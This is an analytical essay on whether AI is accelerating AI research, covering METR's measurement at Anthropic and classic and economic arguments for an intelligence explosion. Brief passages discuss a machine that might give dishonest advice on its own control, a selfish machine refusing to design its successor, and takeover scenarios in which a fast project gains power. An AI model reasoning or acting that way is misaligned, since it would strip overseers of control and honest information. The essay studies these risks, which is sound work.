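Anthropic's June report includes one public measure of overall progress, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete on its own, judged by how long they take a person. METR runs the tests. Anthropic says this length now doubles about every four months, down from seven, so progress on this measure is about 1.75 times as fast as before.

The company's own examples do not fit this neatly. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so growth between these models slowed while Claude was taking over more of the coding. Three models are too few to establish a trend. The test is also near the limit of what it can measure,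 so METR could establish only that Mythos Preview manages "at least" 16 hours.

Faster progress alone would not show that AI caused it. Tom's Hardware noted that the June report does not separate the effect of the loop from the effects of more compute, more data and human-led research.

#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a formal reason to separate these causes. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, define a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

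In July, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) that the model did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting" for the company's research staff. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed.

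The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, likewise did not report a sustained doubling due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In early November, Anthropic disclosed in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company has reason to be careful in such a document, since misleading investors can bring legal penalties.

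#### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The fullest outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic invited METR in, let it interview researchers, and showed it internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and private estimates of how Anthropic's models were progressing.

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores have since risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The newest data points are three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and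 October.

METR's overall judgement gives a wider range than the statistical interval. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that range as 1.3 to 3 and notes that the result applies to tasks that are easy to measure. Claude is strongest at the well-specified work that benchmarks reward, so progress in abilities such as research judgement could be slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. 80,000 Hours adds that a hiring spree, a lot of new data or a big research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's former pace, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace.

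The attribution to AI is much harder to check than the acceleration itself. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

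Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before its sale of shares and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. McCandlish says METR reached its conclusions with complete independence, and METR did disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The redactions are a more serious weakness than the ties, because an honest evaluator can still misread ambiguous evidence, and outsiders cannot see most of that evidence.

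Critics at rival laboratories, speaking for themselves, pointed to the role of compute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee's personal essay, lists David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. Some sceptics complained of a lack of empirical rigour, while others observed that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's statement about training compute answers part of this objection. But a laboratory also uses chips for experiments and for running agents, and an agent's contribution is hard to separate from that of the chips it runs on. If a company can afford to run 30,000 agents at once, part of its acceleration comes from that spending, even if AI does the work.

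Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The central estimate is a speedup of just under two times, with a range that extends well to either side, so her conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "twice as fast" and on accepting the 80% attribution. Linch goes further than METR and writes that "almost all" of the acceleration is due to AI, a much stronger claim than an uncertain 80%.

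#### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

METR also gathered estimates from staff through informal Slack polls and interviews. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, and three times the median in the March poll. However, the polls used different methods and covered different groups of people.

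The gap between 12 and 1.9 could exist even if the staff's estimates are accurate. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain in people's own work would produce a 1.9-fold gain overall if that work had taken about half of the total time and the rest took as long as before. Waiting for experiments could make up much of the other half. But METR's earlier research gives good reason to think that the staff are also overestimating, and the polls don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. Despite its wide range, 1.9 is the better number for judging the loop because it comes from the models that Anthropic actually produced.

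### Which form of the loop the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that AI mainly assists human researchers in the research programme as a whole, though they delegate a growing amount of work to it. According to the Indian Express's report on METR's findings, human researchers remain in control, and much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People also still choose the direction of research at OpenAI.

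Delegated research is already common for single tasks. Anthropic's 26% fits the definition of delegated research, as do the longer OpenAI tasks that agents finish without help. When Anthropic's agents ran a safety research project from start to finish, people still chose the problem and the scoring. Neither company's figures support a claim of full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

This balance could shift quickly, and METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". But the first quarter of the work was probably the easiest to delegate, and the rest contains more of the decisions where a researcher who is choosing well does better than Claude.

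The estimate of roughly doubled progress also applies only to Anthropic, since METR did not examine its rivals and OpenAI's September text contains no comparable number. A doubling could also be a one-time increase to a new steady pace. Whether the gain can produce further gains depends on more than its present size, and METR discussed that question in a July note on the economics of the loop.

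## The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

Progress at twice the old pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. The classic argument for expecting one comes from I.J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It fills only a paragraph there, but it has six steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
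2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. It does so, and the machines it designs do the same in turn.
5. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. So people never need to invent anything else, on one condition: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

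Good does not state the fourth step, which is the subject of most of the later debate. He goes straight from what the machine could do to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow.

Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage almost always drop the condition at the end, along with Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The condition changes the meaning considerably, because Good expects people to learn from the machine itself how to control it. Their control therefore depends on its cooperation, and a machine with bad aims would have no reason to give honest advice. People would have to get alignment right first, and human control would follow from it.

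### From human-level AI to something smarter

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three premises so that opponents would have to say where it fails. The equivalence premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The amplification premise is that this will lead to superintelligence, which he describes as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Soon" can mean decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

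The extension premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI, because improving some methods would not produce greater intelligence. Chalmers observes that parents produce human-level intelligence through sex, but better sex does not produce smarter children. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same brain. Machine learning looks more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Frontier models are made this way, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

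François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejects the extension premise. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he argues that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so a single brain cannot do it alone. This may well be true, but no single brain could design a modern airliner alone either. The extension premise concerns what large groups of people can build with computers and a long record of earlier results, which is how AI laboratories work.

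Chollet argues that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilization. He also argues that general intelligence does not exist, because a mind works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and other people. Both claims appear in the summary of his essay that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform humans in this universe, so failing in a purely random one would not count against it.

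Chalmers has a better reply, that the argument doesn't need general intelligence. It needs some ability, such as programming, that a system with more of it can use to create systems with more still. Gains in this ability must also bring gains in others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and they might not. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which far exceeds people in some areas and falls far below them in others. An explosion in programming ability might therefore produce systems that program extremely well but have poor judgement about everything else. Chalmers thinks it more likely that a system that excels at design could at least build other systems with the missing abilities.

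### Whether the gains keep up

Machines can keep improving forever without getting far. If successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each is better than the last, but none reaches 2. Chalmers therefore adds the premise that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, but if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

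The thesis is about how far intelligence rises and does not specify how long each generation takes. To account for speed, Chalmers separately assumes that AI above the human level will run on hardware much faster than a brain. He quotes an early version of this idea from 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop the series well before that.

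Chalmers defends proportionality with one example. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate his claim in terms of design ability alone, but then Turing's machines would need to have had some design ability themselves, and it isn't obvious that they had any.

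#### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips followed Moore's law, with capacity doubling about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity kept doubling only because labour and capital increased enormously.

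The usual reply is that research effort can grow as ideas become harder to find, which is how chip progress continued for decades. Thorstad allows for this in a footnote, explaining that diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves and leaves open how much research AI could supply. A company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. The loop can therefore speed up despite harder problems if research effort grows fast enough, which depends on the returns to research.

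But AI copies may be less useful than new colleagues. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author answer such sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*. In the paper's forum discussion, a commenter objected that AI copies, unlike new hires, would all bring the same ideas and training. The co-author replied that engineers can retrain and find new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies of one brilliant engineer would help, but said that a company staffed entirely by her copies would share all her blind spots. The evidence so far favours the commenter a little, since Anthropic runs tens of thousands of agents at once and its progress has only about doubled. But those agents are not yet equal to human researchers, so this evidence doesn't show how much copies of a fully capable one would add.

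#### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad sets it out, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the rate at which intelligence changes as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence requires. If a system's design effort grows in step with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is an explosion in the stronger sense.

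Bostrom thinks improvement is likely to become easier. He appeals to Moore's law and supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each doubling was relatively easier than the last. Thorstad's figures on chip research undermine that assumption, because they show that effort was far from constant. Bostrom also expects one-off gains, for instance when a system first gets access to more data or hardware. A reader in the discussion group *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers seem to have used up many of these already. The argument then depends mostly on growth in optimization power, and it could still succeed if AI supplied effort faster than problems became harder.

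#### Yudkowsky's question about reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much additional intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to make better AI, which he calls the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". To illustrate, he describes the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi ran in a Chicago rackets court in 1942, though he warns that uranium is no guide to how minds behave. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which left him ample time to shut it down.

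The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A research loop also has delays. A better training method can go into the next model within months, but an improvement that requires a new chip factory takes years. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more existing hardware, so it can use each improvement to make the next without waiting for factories. He adds that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands AI well enough to make a similar prediction.

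Yudkowsky describes three cases. In a "fizzle", k stays below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more computing power. Thorstad offers some support for this, citing chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing brought roughly linear gains in performance. The explosion is the other extreme, and Yudkowsky defends it using human evolution. He argues that the later steps towards human intelligence did not take exponentially more evolution than the earlier ones, though he calls this summary incredibly oversimplified.

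What he calls "combustion" lies between the two, with k slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. On this view, improvements come from researchers and companies all over the world, and a single AI system, even one as capable as a person, would contribute a tiny fraction of them, so one machine would not design the next mostly by its own efforts. Growth would therefore accelerate gradually, as AI became cheaper and did more of the world's work. It could still become very fast. In an earlier paper, Hanson expected the world economy to end up doubling every month to every year, whereas at 3% growth a year, a doubling takes more than two decades.

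Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on their blogs in late 2008. Yudkowsky later answered that all past growth came from people who could not use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and that AI could. This is a good reason to expect faster growth from AI, but a weaker reason to expect one system to dominate. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that self-improvement would produce a single dominant system only if it were a faster route to progress than alternatives such as buying chips or borrowing from rivals. Developers currently buy their chips from outside and publish enough for others to copy, which fits Hanson's view. However, a few companies do most of the frontier work, which fits it less well.

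#### Bottlenecks

Chollet's remaining objection, in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, is that recursive self-improvement is real but typically does not lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude began to write more code than people could review. Thorstad adds the slow physical work behind computing, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He does not find it plausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

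Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system may find a way around an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium will not push an inserted control rod back out. AI short of chips might, for example, design experiments that need fewer of them. The reply is weaker for bottlenecks such as electricity supply, because clever design won't build a power station in a week. Many bottlenecks would only delay an explosion, but falling returns could end it.

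Thorstad also warns against assuming that acceleration will last. In 1960, researchers modelling world population found that it would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same way.

### Whether anything stops it

Even if a machine can build a better successor, something may prevent it from doing so. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters and divides them into situational ones, such as a war or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, where people or machines choose not to continue. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

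Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the creation of AI, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Pachocki gave a similar reason for OpenAI's pursuit of recursive self-improvement, but about rival companies rather than rival states. Even a temporary defeater can matter, though, because a pause sustained for a few years would change how the transition feels while leaving the argument's conclusion intact.

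### What a partial loop can support

Today's AI falls far short of Good's first condition. Even in AI research, Claude is still much worse than skilled people at choosing goals. Research in which AI assists people therefore cannot meet the condition as Good wrote it.

But Good assumes more than he needs, because his argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. An AI system that was bad at poetry could still start the loop. Chalmers goes further and says that in principle the process need not begin at the human level, as long as a system can improve itself or design a better one. Later writers choose various starting points.

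| Work | Where the argument begins | Form of the loop that reaches this point |
|---|---|---|
| Good | AI far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | None, since even full RSI requires less |
| Thorstad, on Bostrom | AI supplies more design effort as it becomes more intelligent | Delegated research, once AI does most of the design |
| *Rebooting the singularity* | AI becomes able to contribute to AI research | Assisted research |

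The lower starting points make the argument easier to apply to the present, but they leave more of it to prove. In assisted research, people and AI design the next model together, so Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to hold for the whole team. A model that is 10% better must make the team about 10% better at producing models. This cannot continue while people keep the same share of the work. If they still do half of it at the same speed, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to twofold, however good the AI becomes. The limit rises to fourfold if their share falls to a quarter, and to eightfold if it falls to an eighth.

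So such a partial loop can lead to Good's conclusion only if successive generations of AI keep taking over work that earlier ones left to people. The steep rise in Anthropic's automation index suggests that this is happening. OpenAI's records support the argument less, because its agents still do very little high-level planning, and the work left to people may be the hardest to hand over.

Some economists reach a more dramatic result from partial automation. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which explosive growth requires automating only 13% of tasks, if this happens equally in every sector. The model covers the whole economy, including research on computer hardware, where automating a task has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. The explosion is in economic growth, and people could still be doing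 most tasks when it began, whereas Good concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and a co-author, likewise starts from AI that accelerates research and forecasts that a century of technological progress could fit into a few years. Institutions would struggle to cope with such a period even if no machine ever met Good's definition.

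#### When delegated research is enough

Delegated research comes closer, since AI does most of the design work. It begins to satisfy the weaker version of the argument when the tasks left to people, choosing goals and judging results, no longer limit its speed. Suppose one round of improvement takes 100 days, and people spend ten of them on those tasks. If AI cuts the other 90 days to one, each round takes 11 days, which is about nine times as fast. AI could improve a lot in a year at that rate. But people would account for ten of the 11 days, so any further acceleration would have to come from shortening their part.

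A company in a race would then have a strong incentive to shorten the review or let AI do it. If it also let AI choose the goals, delegated research would become full RSI. The modern argument starts roughly here. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) begin with AI that can fully automate AI research and development, and ask how much software improvements could then increase its capabilities without additional computing hardware. They do not require AI to be better than people at everything else.

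Bostrom describes an earlier milestone, which the summary in *Superintelligence 6* calls the "crossover", when much of the effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself. METR's figures allow a rough comparison. If progress at Anthropic runs at 1.9 times its former pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is responsible for a little over a third of the present pace. That might already count as "much" of the effort, though people would still contribute more. METR's estimate is too uncertain to establish that the crossover has happened.

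The present loop therefore supports a forecast of faster progress and gives some reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously. To forecast an explosion, one must also assume that AI will learn to do the research tasks it is now worst at, and that the returns will hold up when it does.

### Speed and control are separate conclusions

An intelligence explosion would not by itself determine who controls the result. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine can design a better one, but that it could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Three years later, he also wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

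Chalmers likewise leaves open whether an explosion would be good or bad, and Yudkowsky says the outcome would depend strictly on the AI's goals. Getting from speed to a loss of human control requires further premises about the systems' goals and what they could do to people who tried to stop them. Bostrom's argument for catastrophe includes such premises, but it also relies on speed, because a project that moved far ahead within days or months could gain power before anyone else reacted.

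Thorstad concludes that doubts about the explosion weaken that argument. With slower progress, rivals have time to compete for power, and people have time to learn about the systems and respond. He accepts that other arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an explosion, though he thinks their proponents have more to prove. A slow takeoff gives people time to correct mistakes, but they could still gradually hand over control.

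## When a research loop speeds itself up

Economists have a standard model for studying whether the returns to research diminish. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for innovation in general, and many recent papers on an intelligence explosion adapt it to AI. Most of these versions model the growth of software efficiency, meaning how much AI work developers get out of a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

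### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency and L the research effort that goes into improving it. The model is then:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the growth rate therefore falls over time, and laboratories must keep hiring to maintain it.

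Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency speeds research up by a factor of 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and slows it by a factor of 2^β because the remaining problems are harder.

The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. If r is above 1, doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. That supplies more than enough AI labour to double the effort again, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, the larger workforce offsets the harder problems, and efficiency grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. If r is below 1, efficiency still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

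Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes four months. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The intervals run 4 months, 3.7, 3.5 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only about 60 months. The model diverges, which means that efficiency passes every finite level within about five years. Other values of β give very different results:

| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | When the model diverges |
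|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 times as long | 19 months | After about 21 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 30 months | After about 5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | Equally long | 40 months | Never |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times as long | 67 months | Never |

Even the slowest of these cases brings a thousandfold gain in under six years. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but the change might still feel fast to people living through it.

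The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the timing also depends on the starting pace and the gap between λ and β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. In the example above, the same tenfold speed-up takes about four and a half years if r is 1.2 and 19 months if r is 2.

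Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the many people who co-wrote that paper, which states that the loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Both had already written about the loop for their companies.

### Why nothing real becomes infinite

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would become infinite. Software probably has some best possible form, and growth would level off as it approached that form. Ord's more original point is that a real loop improves in steps, while the equation treats improvement as continuous. He calls the time each step takes the generation time.

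He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. In AI research the steps can last months or years. If the steps never become shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. For example, a system that starts at 1 and adds the square of its current level at each step goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, which is much faster than exponential growth but never reaches infinity.

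Infinite growth would need the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero, which seems very unlikely. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Developers could partly get round this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

None of this means that progress before the limit will be slow. Ord points out that the accelerating curve might hold for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. He also argues that the standard model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because AI in the model becomes cheaper to run but no cleverer. Real developers could pursue both improvements, so the model is something of a lower bound.

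### When people still do part of the work

Suppose AI supplies only part of the research effort, so that each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain g times as large. The loop then multiplies the original gain by 1 + g + g² + g³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. If g is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the loop sustains itself.

The multiplier rises slowly at first and then steeply. It is 2 when g is 0.5, 2.5 when g is 0.6, 10 when g is 0.9 and 20 when g is 0.95. A loop that strengthened at a steady rate would therefore bring modest gains for a long time and much larger ones as g approached 1. If Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration came entirely from the loop and had already taken full effect, its g would be a little under 0.5.

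With full automation, research effort rises one for one with efficiency, so g equals r. With partial automation, effort rises by less, which makes g smaller than r, and the loop can fail to sustain itself even in a field with good returns.

#### Why the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the present loop has reached that threshold. They ask whether AI progress shows "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

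Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much efficiency rises with research effort (r), how much capability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. They set r at 1 because both efficiency and research inputs seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate its response to efficiency from how the index has risen with training compute. On these estimates, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

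The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues have suggests that each point raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% a point. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a g of about 0.6 and a multiplier of about 2.5, though Cunningham and colleagues do not do this calculation.

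The 9% is probably too high as an average, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But they also expect each extra point on the index to have a larger effect than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest point may therefore have added more than 9%.

The conclusion also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. With that estimate, the same formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which would mean the loop is already self-sustaining. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the calculation assumes, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

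The best available estimate is thus that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but this estimate is weak. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also place the gains from AI below the threshold, but expect that newer systems are approaching it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the threshold need not correspond to a particular level of capability, because it depends on how the whole research process feeds back into itself.

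#### Growth spurts

Even after crossing the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress, as Amdahl's law describes. Some improvements also have little room to grow. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

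There is already some sign of this pattern. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite several well-known researchers who see AI agents contributing to frontier research but making only the easier advances. If they are right, the agents' early contributions may be a poor guide to their later ones.

Acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become much better at optimizing software, where it can test changes immediately, without improving as fast at work that depends on slow or costly feedback. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example. The research loop would then speed itself up with much less effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, although a narrow system might discover a learning method that helped everywhere.

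### What r might be

To estimate r, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This works if both have grown steadily, because the extra effort must then have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The method requires good data on both rates, but no theory of intelligence.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made the best-known case that r is high enough. They argued from past research that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They drew heavily on work by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho, whose own 2024 survey of methods is less encouraging for an explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these and later estimates and adds a new one:

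| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Parker Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Parker Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
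| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. The central estimate for chess is the clearest exception, but chess is very different from training a frontier model. The estimate for language models is higher and comes from a more relevant field. But all the figures come from a period when people did most of the research, so they may not apply to an AI workforce.

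A small change in assumptions can move Tadepalli's estimate of r from above 1 to below it. He puts growth in efficiency at 0.92 a year and growth in research staff at 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale, and divides the first by the second to get 1.07. He leaves out the chips used for experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues count as an input. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the laboratories' staff. If chips for experiments grew at that rate and counted for half of the research inputs, Tadepalli's ratio would fall to about 0.9.

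#### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's main contribution is to separate two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability. His model treats AI research as a collection of tasks. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, both for students and for large numbers of weak AI systems.

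An explosion requires both AI's capabilities and its efficiency to improve fast enough. Without new capabilities, AI finishes its own tasks efficiently, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If efficiency doesn't improve, the AI workforce doesn't grow, and a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks. In the model, the share of tasks left to people must keep shrinking quickly, but it never has to reach zero.

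Tadepalli measures capability by combining METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete with how long the tasks in METR's tests take people. On his central estimate, each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Capability then improves about three times as fast as an explosion needs, so the doubt is mostly about efficiency. This calculation assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, but choosing a good research question may take a person only an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

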